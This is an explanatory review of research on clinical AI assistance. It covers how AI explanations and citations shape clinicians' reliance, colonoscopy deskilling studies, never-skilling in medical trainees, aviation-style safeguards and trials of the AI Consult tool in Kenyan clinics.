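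The ranked list may deserve more concern, since many copilots offer one. In three of the seven cases where its top diagnosis was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, yet radiologists usually chose the top one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others.

A larger study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that explanations did not help clinicians. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and wrong advice did not mislead them. Laypeople trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople's accuracy improved by about 13% when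 the AI was right, and that clinical training greatly reduced the influence of explanations but did not remove it.

Some clinicians resisted wrong advice, while some dermatologists gave up right answers for CORA's wrong ones. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the explanations may account for part of the difference, because a doctor can dismiss a model's general remarks about a rash more easily than a passage from a guideline.

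Studies across medicine disagree on whether explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found 13 studies of explanations that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Explanations differ too much for one answer to apply to all of them.

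### When reasoning crowds out what only the human knows

Seeing an AI's reasoning might also change how much weight people give to facts the AI didn't have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, in which 752 people recruited online played hiring managers.

Each participant decided whether a company should hire each candidate, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a personality rating, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Some participants saw none of the AI's reasoning, some saw a short version and some saw a long one.

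| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when the participant knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to the AI more, even though they had already made their own decision and knew what the AI was missing. They lost only a modest part of the benefit of their extra knowledge, keeping more than four fifths of it even with the long version of the reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the first 20 candidates. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy on those candidates, which left less room for a gain.

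Hiring by formula is very different from medicine, and these participants had no professional experience to draw on. Doctors might be more confident in what they know about a patient, or might find reasoning in their own technical language more persuasive. But the experiment casts doubt on the simple remedy of labelling each answer with the information the AI lacked, because the participants had that information and still gave the AI's advice too much weight.

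### Which displays allow a check

A display lets a clinician check an answer if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong, and if the clinician can recognise the difference. Jabbour's heatmaps met the first condition, since they showed the biased models relying on the wrong parts of the image, but most clinicians evidently did not recognise the problem. Step-by-step reasoning often fails the first condition, because a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a clinician who finds no fault in them has not necessarily checked anything. On present evidence, this kind of reasoning mainly serves to persuade, which is useful when the model is usually right and the clinician has no knowledge that the model lacks.

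A citation is a better basis for a check than an explanation, because the cited passage existed before the AI gave its answer and can contradict it. When physicians in the CORA study found no support in the citations, they kept 23 of 25 right answers. They were much worse at telling a passage that proved the answer from one that was only on the right topic. The researchers suggest that software should warn when a search has found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or just matches its subject, and require a specific check before a clinician changes an answer. Software could also search for the passage that best distinguishes its answer from the clinician's, which in the rosacea case would be one about bumps rather than redness.

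Some displays link a claim to evidence that the reader can inspect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), members of the public judged a chatbot's statements about data. Links to the steps of the analysis behind each statement tended to make correct statements seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate, which is what appropriate reliance requires. An error in a statement could be visible in those steps. The medical equivalent might be a link from "kidney function is falling" to the patient's last three blood results.

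Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which display to buy. Spitzer's radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the form they saw. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), doctors discussed several ways of explaining an AI's assessment of how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the one that resembled their own clinical reasoning, but a different display let them check individual tumour sites on the scan and find the AI's mistakes.

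## The colonoscopy studies: unaided skill after working with AI

Experiments that test clinicians while they can see an AI's advice can't show how months of working with AI affect their unaided skill. Most of the direct evidence on deskilling, the loss of an ability a clinician once had, comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, make the same kind of search hundreds of times a year, and clinics count what they find. In Poland, experienced endoscopists working without AI found growths in fewer patients after their clinics introduced it. A Norwegian trial and a Japanese study found no clear decline.

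### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) measures how often this search succeeds:

ADR = colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of endoscopists with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. The US target is 35%. The measure is crude, because an endoscopist who finds one adenoma and misses three others scores the same as one who finds all four.

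A detection aid analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. Some aids also make a sound. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to bring every fold of the bowel into view. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) cites pooled results from 44 randomised trials, in which the ADR was 44.7% with an aid and 36.7% without one. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, though, and no randomised trial has yet shown that these aids prevent bowel cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026.

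### The Polish study

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection aid at the end of 2021. From then on, the exam date determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the aid was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

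| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, says in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* that the team knew of no earlier study suggesting that regular AI use harms clinicians' performance of a task that matters to patients.

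The bottom row of the table complicates that reading, because detection was lower than before AI arrived even with AI on, although the difference could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had only stopped searching for themselves, the AI's boxes should have made up for much of the loss. A fall in both groups could equally come from something that affected every procedure, such as different patients or a busier schedule. Or the aid may have added little in these clinics, in which case a loss of skill would show with AI on as well. Aids do sometimes add little, as when Zhou's own hospital in California tried one for three months and found no significant benefit.

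The known differences between patients before and after AI arrived don't account for the fall in detection. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), a slightly larger fall than in the raw figures. But Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether later patients were assigned to unaided examinations purely by chance. If staff sometimes chose AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the unaided group.

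The number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been tired or short of time, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A Montreal analysis of 1,700 procedures, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, gives some reason to doubt that tiredness explains the fall. Unaided detection there was about the same late in an endoscopist's day (40.9%) as early on (39.4%), while detection with AI dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. A crowded schedule could still have made the Polish endoscopists withdraw the camera faster, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't report withdrawal times.

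Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. A doctor could drop a new habit much sooner than relearn a lost skill.

Even if AI did cause a fall, it may have been smaller than six points. With this many patients, only an observed fall of about 4.5 points or more would have been statistically significant. If the true fall were three points, a study of this size would usually not produce a significant result, and any significant fall it did show would be too large. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed the same, but the endoscopists found only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a change.

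If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on the trials that made AI look useful. Yuichi Mori, another of the researchers, suggests that endoscopists in those trials' unaided groups may already have got used to AI and so searched less well than before. A trial started in Poland after AI was introduced would have shown AI raising detection by 2.9 percentage points, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been before AI arrived. Zhou replies that Mori's suggestion is hard to support without knowing which trials used endoscopists who had worked with AI.

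### Where the endoscopist looks

The proposed mechanism is that endoscopists look at the screen differently when they use AI. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen when a detection aid was running, and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the aid to draw a box around a suspected polyp when they should be searching. Their letter appeared alongside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues reply to the Polish study.

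Shorter eye movements are not necessarily worse, since an endoscopist who trusts the software to watch the edges of the screen might look harder at the centre. More importantly, Troya and colleagues found the shorter movements while the aid was running. Narrower gaze could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the aid was off. Researchers could test this by tracking the same endoscopists' eyes during unaided procedures before and after months of AI use.

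### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more than 1,000. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

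Norway's national registry doesn't record the ADR, so the trial used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while the AI was on (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). More than half of that gain appears to remain in the 36.3%, mostly because three of the seven endoscopists, who had found the fewest polyps at the start, performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four, who did nearly all the rest, went from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it. An analysis that allowed for differences between endoscopists showed almost no change (odds ratio 1.03).

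Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI left unaided skill neither better nor worse. The confidence intervals support a weaker conclusion.

| Unaided detection, before and after AI | Procedures | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 1,443 | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Norway, experienced | 2,120 | 0.93 | 0.76 to 1.12 |
| Norway, inexperienced | 1,154 | 1.03 | 0.79 to 1.34 |

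For the experienced Norwegians, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. It excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but both it and the Polish interval include a fall of three or four points. For the inexperienced group, the interval runs from a fall of five points to a rise of nearly seven. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between endoscopists, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in the experienced group and a 60% chance in the inexperienced one.

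The two studies also measured different things. An endoscopist who began to overlook 3 mm adenomas would have a lower ADR but the same score on the Norwegian measure. Unlike the Polish ADR, the Norwegian measure includes serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. It also depends on the endoscopist's estimate of a polyp's size, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that beginners tend to overestimate size.

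The timing of the measurements may matter more. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for about half of their procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. If so, both results could be right, and endoscopists at a hospital that used AI every day would show the same decline as the Polish ones whenever the software was off.

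The Norwegian trial was a weak test of deskilling in one respect. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have disliked the software and made little use of it. If so, they had little reason to lose skill from working with it.

The trial also had no group that never used AI. The inexperienced endoscopists' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and ordinary practice over that time might have improved their detection and hidden a loss of skill. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely.

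### The Japanese study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its endoscopists for three years. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then used a running total to track whether the endoscopists found adenomas more or less often than expected over time.

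In the rooms without AI, endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% before the study kept improving, and those who started lower showed no significant change. These endoscopists were using AI in other rooms throughout, as the Polish ones were, so the idea that deskilling lasts only as long as exposure to AI can't by itself explain why the Japanese and Polish results differ.

The long follow-up is a strength, but endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons over those three years. Pedersen and colleagues make this criticism, which also applies to their own trial. Without a similar hospital that had no AI to compare with, nobody knows whether the strong detectors would have improved even faster without AI, or whether the weak ones would have improved at all.

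Together, the three studies make it unlikely that experienced endoscopists suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, but they don't rule out a loss of a few points while AI is in regular use. Sánchez, whose review includes only the Polish study, rates the evidence for deskilling as an early signal. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials. One good design would randomly assign clinics to receive AI now or a year later, and measure unaided detection in both groups over the same months.

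### Trainees and never-skilling

A trainee who starts with AI may never learn a skill that an experienced doctor can lose and recover. Future rheumatologists, surgeons and GPs are training in clinics that already have these tools. In *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, Bedard explains that a doctor might welcome AI for herself but still worry about her students because she is confident that she has already mastered what doctors do.

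*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the term never-skilling to Berzin and Topol, who introduced it together with mis-skilling (learning something wrong from an AI's errors). A *Nature Medicine* article from May 2026, led by researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, developed the idea of never-skilling for medical education. Cottingham (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that the article proposes three ways it could happen: the AI supplies answers, so the student never has to reason towards one; the student doesn't learn when to trust the AI and when to check it; and the student stops monitoring their own thinking, so they don't notice when they are unsure.

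Nguyen cites a US study of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1% of patients had an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. The doctor's first task is therefore to keep several explanations in mind, and Nguyen fears that trainees will not learn this skill.

In endoscopy, the equivalent skill is a systematic search. Grover, a physician who writes about AI in endoscopy, argues that trainees who use a detection aid may not develop their own search pattern, because the device seems to provide one. He adds that there are no definitive data on how these trainees differ from those who learn without AI.

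The best experimental evidence on learning, however, suggests that AI can support it. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught Chinese medical students with no radiology experience to judge whether spots on lung scans were cancer. In the second of two experiments, 240 students had a lecture and a short workshop and then judged 30 scans. All of them judged the last 15 without AI.

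| Earlier help from AI | Accuracy on the last 15 scans |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| AI's probabilities during the workshop | 82% |
| AI's full output on the first 15 scans | 88% |

The students who had practised with AI also caught more of the cancers when they later worked without it. They seem to have treated its output as worked examples. This fits a finding from educational research, discussed in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, that guidance helps people who know almost nothing about a task but can get in the way once they have some expertise.

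The first experiment, with 336 students, was less reassuring. Students who had AI only in the workshop were later more accurate without it than students who never had it (71% against 68%), because they raised fewer false alarms. But they also caught about five percentage points fewer of the cancers, which makes their overall performance worse if a missed cancer is much more harmful than an unnecessary scan.

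He and colleagues also checked whether students who learn from the same AI come to make the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less valuable. They simulated panels of three students who decided by majority. Among students who had practised with AI, panels were three percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the members' errors were independent. For students without AI, the gap was five points, so practising with one AI didn't make the students' errors more alike.

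These beginners took the unaided test immediately afterwards. Their results show that students can learn from AI, but not that they would remember anything a month later or become good radiologists. The kind of AI also matters. The lung software gave a probability and some measurements, which students had to relate to the scan, whereas a chat assistant can write out the diagnosis, the reasons and the plan, leaving the student nothing to work out.

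Most studies of students using chat assistants are short, and few test what the students can do afterwards without one. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so students couldn't tell from feeling influenced whether the influence was good. The study provides evidence about reliance but didn't measure what the students learned.

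*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a small crossover trial, came closer to measuring learning. It found that 44 students prepared better for class and contributed more to the discussion when they had a chatbot built around their course. It found no significant difference in what the students remembered later, but a trial this small could easily have missed one.

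There is very little longitudinal evidence. An editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discusses a study that followed students over time and linked their use of AI to critical thinking, with supervision accounting for part of the association. The benefit of supervision was weaker for students with little experience of AI. The study can't show that AI improved anyone's thinking, because students who already think critically may also use the tools better. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat describes never-skilling as a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking. The evidence that never-skilling doesn't happen is just as weak, because nobody has yet compared doctors who trained with AI for years with similar doctors who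 trained without it.

### Does it matter if the skill goes?

Doctors have given up skills before when a machine did the job better. Van de Sande and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. On this view, the right response to the Polish result is to redesign the work, not abandon AI. The argument would be stronger with evidence that the endoscopists had improved at something else, but the Polish study wasn't designed to measure that.

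Some loss of unaided skill may also be worth accepting because average detection can still rise. Suppose the ADR rises by eight points when AI is on, as in the pooled trials, and falls by six points when it is off, as in Poland. Average detection then rises as long as AI is on for more than 43% of procedures (6 ÷ 14), which a clinic with AI in every room would easily exceed. If Mori is right that the trials exaggerate the benefit, the threshold is higher. With a gain of only three points, it would be 67%.

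The average does not show the cases in which the AI fails. A detection aid can fail without any sign. When it misses a flat growth, no box appears and the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy bowel, so only an endoscopist who is still searching will see the growth. Losing that skill is therefore riskier than forgetting long division, because calculators rarely make mistakes and a broken one is usually easy to recognise. Detection aids also help less, or less consistently, with serrated lesions and advanced adenomas than with adenomas in general, so the endoscopist's own skill may matter most for some of the growths that are most dangerous to miss.

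Allan Tucker, a computer scientist whose comments Science Media Centre Spain also published, describes both positions. One is that lost skill doesn't matter if doctors and AI together find more cancer. The opposing view is that a biased AI without proper supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, quotes the view that the important skill for doctors in future will be challenging an AI's output and overriding it if necessary. But doctors may need unaided skill to do this. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and they had presumably gained that experience by reading thousands of images themselves.

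A hospital can let clinicians lose a skill if the AI's failures are obvious and someone else can step in when they happen. It should protect skills that clinicians need to notice a failure, or that a patient will need within minutes if the software stops working.

### What pilots do

Airlines faced this problem decades ago. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, who include eye doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, describe an "automation paradox". Automation erodes pilots' skill and awareness, which creates a need for more automation, which erodes them further. They give the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots were relying on an automatic system to control their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the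 air.

Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also have to train in simulators, and the European Union requires 48 hours every three years. Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for medicine:

- Practising clinicians would do a minimum amount of work without AI, and hospitals would use the results to detect any decline.
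- Trainees might not get AI tools for clinical care until they had reached basic competence.
- Clinicians would rehearse cases in which the AI fails.
- Hospitals would sometimes switch the AI off without warning, to see whether staff could still work safely.

Van de Sande and colleagues independently recommend scheduling practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it.

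Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Aircraft of one model are alike and patients are not, and aviation has stronger and better-funded central oversight. An automatic landing system also has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. A language model comes with no such stated limits, so a doctor may not know when to take over.

Practising without automation is also riskier in medicine than in aviation. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day adds little risk for the passengers. If a detection aid really adds eight percentage points to the ADR, then in every 100 colonoscopies an endoscopist does without it for practice, about eight patients leave with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find, though many of these would be tiny. Doctors who read stored images can avoid this risk by recording their own opinion before looking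 at the AI's result. An endoscopist could get the same protection only by inspecting the bowel twice, which takes longer and is unpleasant for the patient.

Nobody knows how much unaided practice is enough to maintain skill. After AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital is likely to require. If AI caused their decline, unaided practice alone didn't prevent it, and they may also have needed feedback on what they were missing. But the decline may have had another cause, which would remove the strongest evidence for requiring unaided practice in colonoscopy.

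Checking individual doctors would be difficult too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and about 820 from after it. None of the Norwegian endoscopists did more than 325 in any phase. A faster method would be to show endoscopists recorded videos in which experts have found every polyp, and count how many the endoscopists spot. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests the people who grade its images in a similar way. The videos would test how well someone spots polyps, which is the skill that detection aids are most likely to replace, but not how well they steer the camera.

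## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: an assistant that interrupts only when it sees a possible error

AI Consult runs inside the medical records system of a clinic network in Nairobi. It checks an entry after the clinician has written it and interrupts only if it detects a serious problem, so the clinician always thinks first. A colonoscopy aid, by contrast, marks growths while the endoscopist is still searching. Two large studies have tested AI Consult in working clinics. In the first, physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors by clinicians who had the tool. The second, a randomised trial, found no significant effect on patient outcomes.

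### From a button to a background check

Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, relies mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. They see patients of every age, often with no senior colleague to consult.

The 2024 version of AI Consult was a button that clinicians could click for an opinion. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report that monthly use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians clicked the button mainly when a case seemed unclear. A tool that works only when clicked can't catch the errors clinicians make when they feel sure, so Obong’o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives.

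Clinicians who did ask often made poor use of the answer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these visits and found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%). Its advice led clinicians to remove or reduce only about a fifth of the risks in their own first notes. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but they do not show that clinicians were telling good advice from bad. The reviewers found no patient who was harmed by clinicians following the AI's advice.

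### When it interrupts

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced the button in January 2025. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply takes less than three seconds on average and has one of three colours:

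- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

After a red alert, the clinician can change the decision, which triggers a new check, or keep it. In one visit, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug, for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test showed no parasites. AI Consult gave a red alert, and the clinician removed the drug.

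Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. A check that runs too early may flag problems in a history that the clinician is still typing.

This order lets clinicians form their own view, but GPT-4o reads that view before judging it. Because of content steering, a green tick could mean that the diagnosis is sound or that the clinician's view led the model to approve a mistake. The table shows how often physicians later found an error for each colour of AI Consult's final response.

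| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

The colours are informative, except for tests, but a clinician who assumes green means there are no errors will miss many. A third of the treatment plans that ended on green contained an error.

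### How many warnings are too many

Alert fatigue sets in when clinicians see so many needless warnings that they stop paying attention to them. In early tests, AI Consult gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common to justify an interruption. Penda relaxed the threshold for these gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need those measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

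A more sensitive alert setting can lead clinicians to correct fewer errors. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 1,000 visits contain a serious error, each visit produces at most one alert, and clinicians can't easily tell good alerts from needless ones.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that trigger an alert | 100 | 160 |
| Needless alerts | 25 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that clinicians act on | 80% | 40% |
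| Errors corrected | 80 | 64 |
| Unnecessary changes | 20 | 160 |

With the loose threshold, the AI detects 60 more errors, but clinicians correct 16 fewer, and it interrupts 560 visits instead of 125. Clinicians would correct more errors than with the strict threshold only if they acted on over half of the alerts, and they would then also make more unnecessary changes. To choose a threshold, a hospital therefore has to measure how clinicians respond to alerts as well as how accurate the AI is.

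AI Consult interrupts more often than the term "safety net" suggests. At the start of the 2025 study, at least one of its first checks came back red in about 45% of visits. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, and one said the tool kept changing its approach to treatment.

### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. For the control group, the AI ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its responses without showing them to anyone. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. They asked 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

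The main results cover the last seven weeks. The error rates below are approximate, because they come from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
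| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

With the tool, about one fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error. But the physicians judged errors from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. So some of the improvement may be in what clinicians recorded, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. Ratings by language models generally showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already checked the AI group's notes.

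In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the calls. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

Staff at Penda, which developed AI Consult with OpenAI, led the study. OpenAI paid for it, helped analyse and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far the developers' interests could have affected the results, but those interests make a trial by other researchers more valuable.

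### Coaching clinicians to respond

During the first month, clinicians often failed to act on AI Consult's red alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one final response was red. The rate began at 35–40% in both groups, even though the control group never saw the alerts. This meant that many clinicians with the tool were missing or ignoring its alerts.

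In March, Penda started a campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, managers coached clinicians individually, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. Treatment errors were 12.7% less common with the tool during the campaign, compared with 4.3% in the first month, before it began. But errors in history-taking and tests were already 16.7% and 13.8% less common with the tool in that first month.

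Coaching probably helped, but the study can't show how much. Penda had also sped up the software during the first month, because responses were reaching clinicians too late to be useful. The study didn't randomly assign clinicians to coaching, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

Ranking clinicians this way could also weaken their independent judgement, because it rewards clearing red alerts whether or not the alerts are right. Among the most compliant tenth of clinicians, the left-in-red rate fell to zero. They may have corrected every real problem, or stopped overruling the AI even when they had good reason to. A fairer score would use a sample of alerts that physicians had reviewed, and give clinicians credit for rejecting the incorrect ones.

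### The randomised trial

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran in Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Three Penda authors of the earlier study also took part, but none of the paper's authors are from OpenAI. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

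The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate instead favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

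The adjustment probably matters so much because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result shows a clear benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

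The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians in the control group may also have already learned from AI Consult. They worked in clinics that had offered the button in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits rated clinicians' work more highly when the clinicians had the tool. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. The tool also let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, which could improve the notes more than the care patients received.

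A separate review of 1,000 red alerts suggests why better advice didn't clearly help patients. Experts judged 918 of the alerts mostly or entirely sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 fully followed alerts and all 82 alerts with questionable advice, the remaining 439 would be cases in which a clinician failed to follow sound advice fully. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than automation bias, at least for red alerts.

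### Do clinicians learn from the warnings?

The best sign that clinicians learned from AI Consult is a fall in red alerts on its first check of a section, before the clinician could correct it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits with at least one such alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% in the control group. Easier cases or a change in the software therefore can't readily explain the fall. Red alerts on first drafts of treatment plans also became less common, by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

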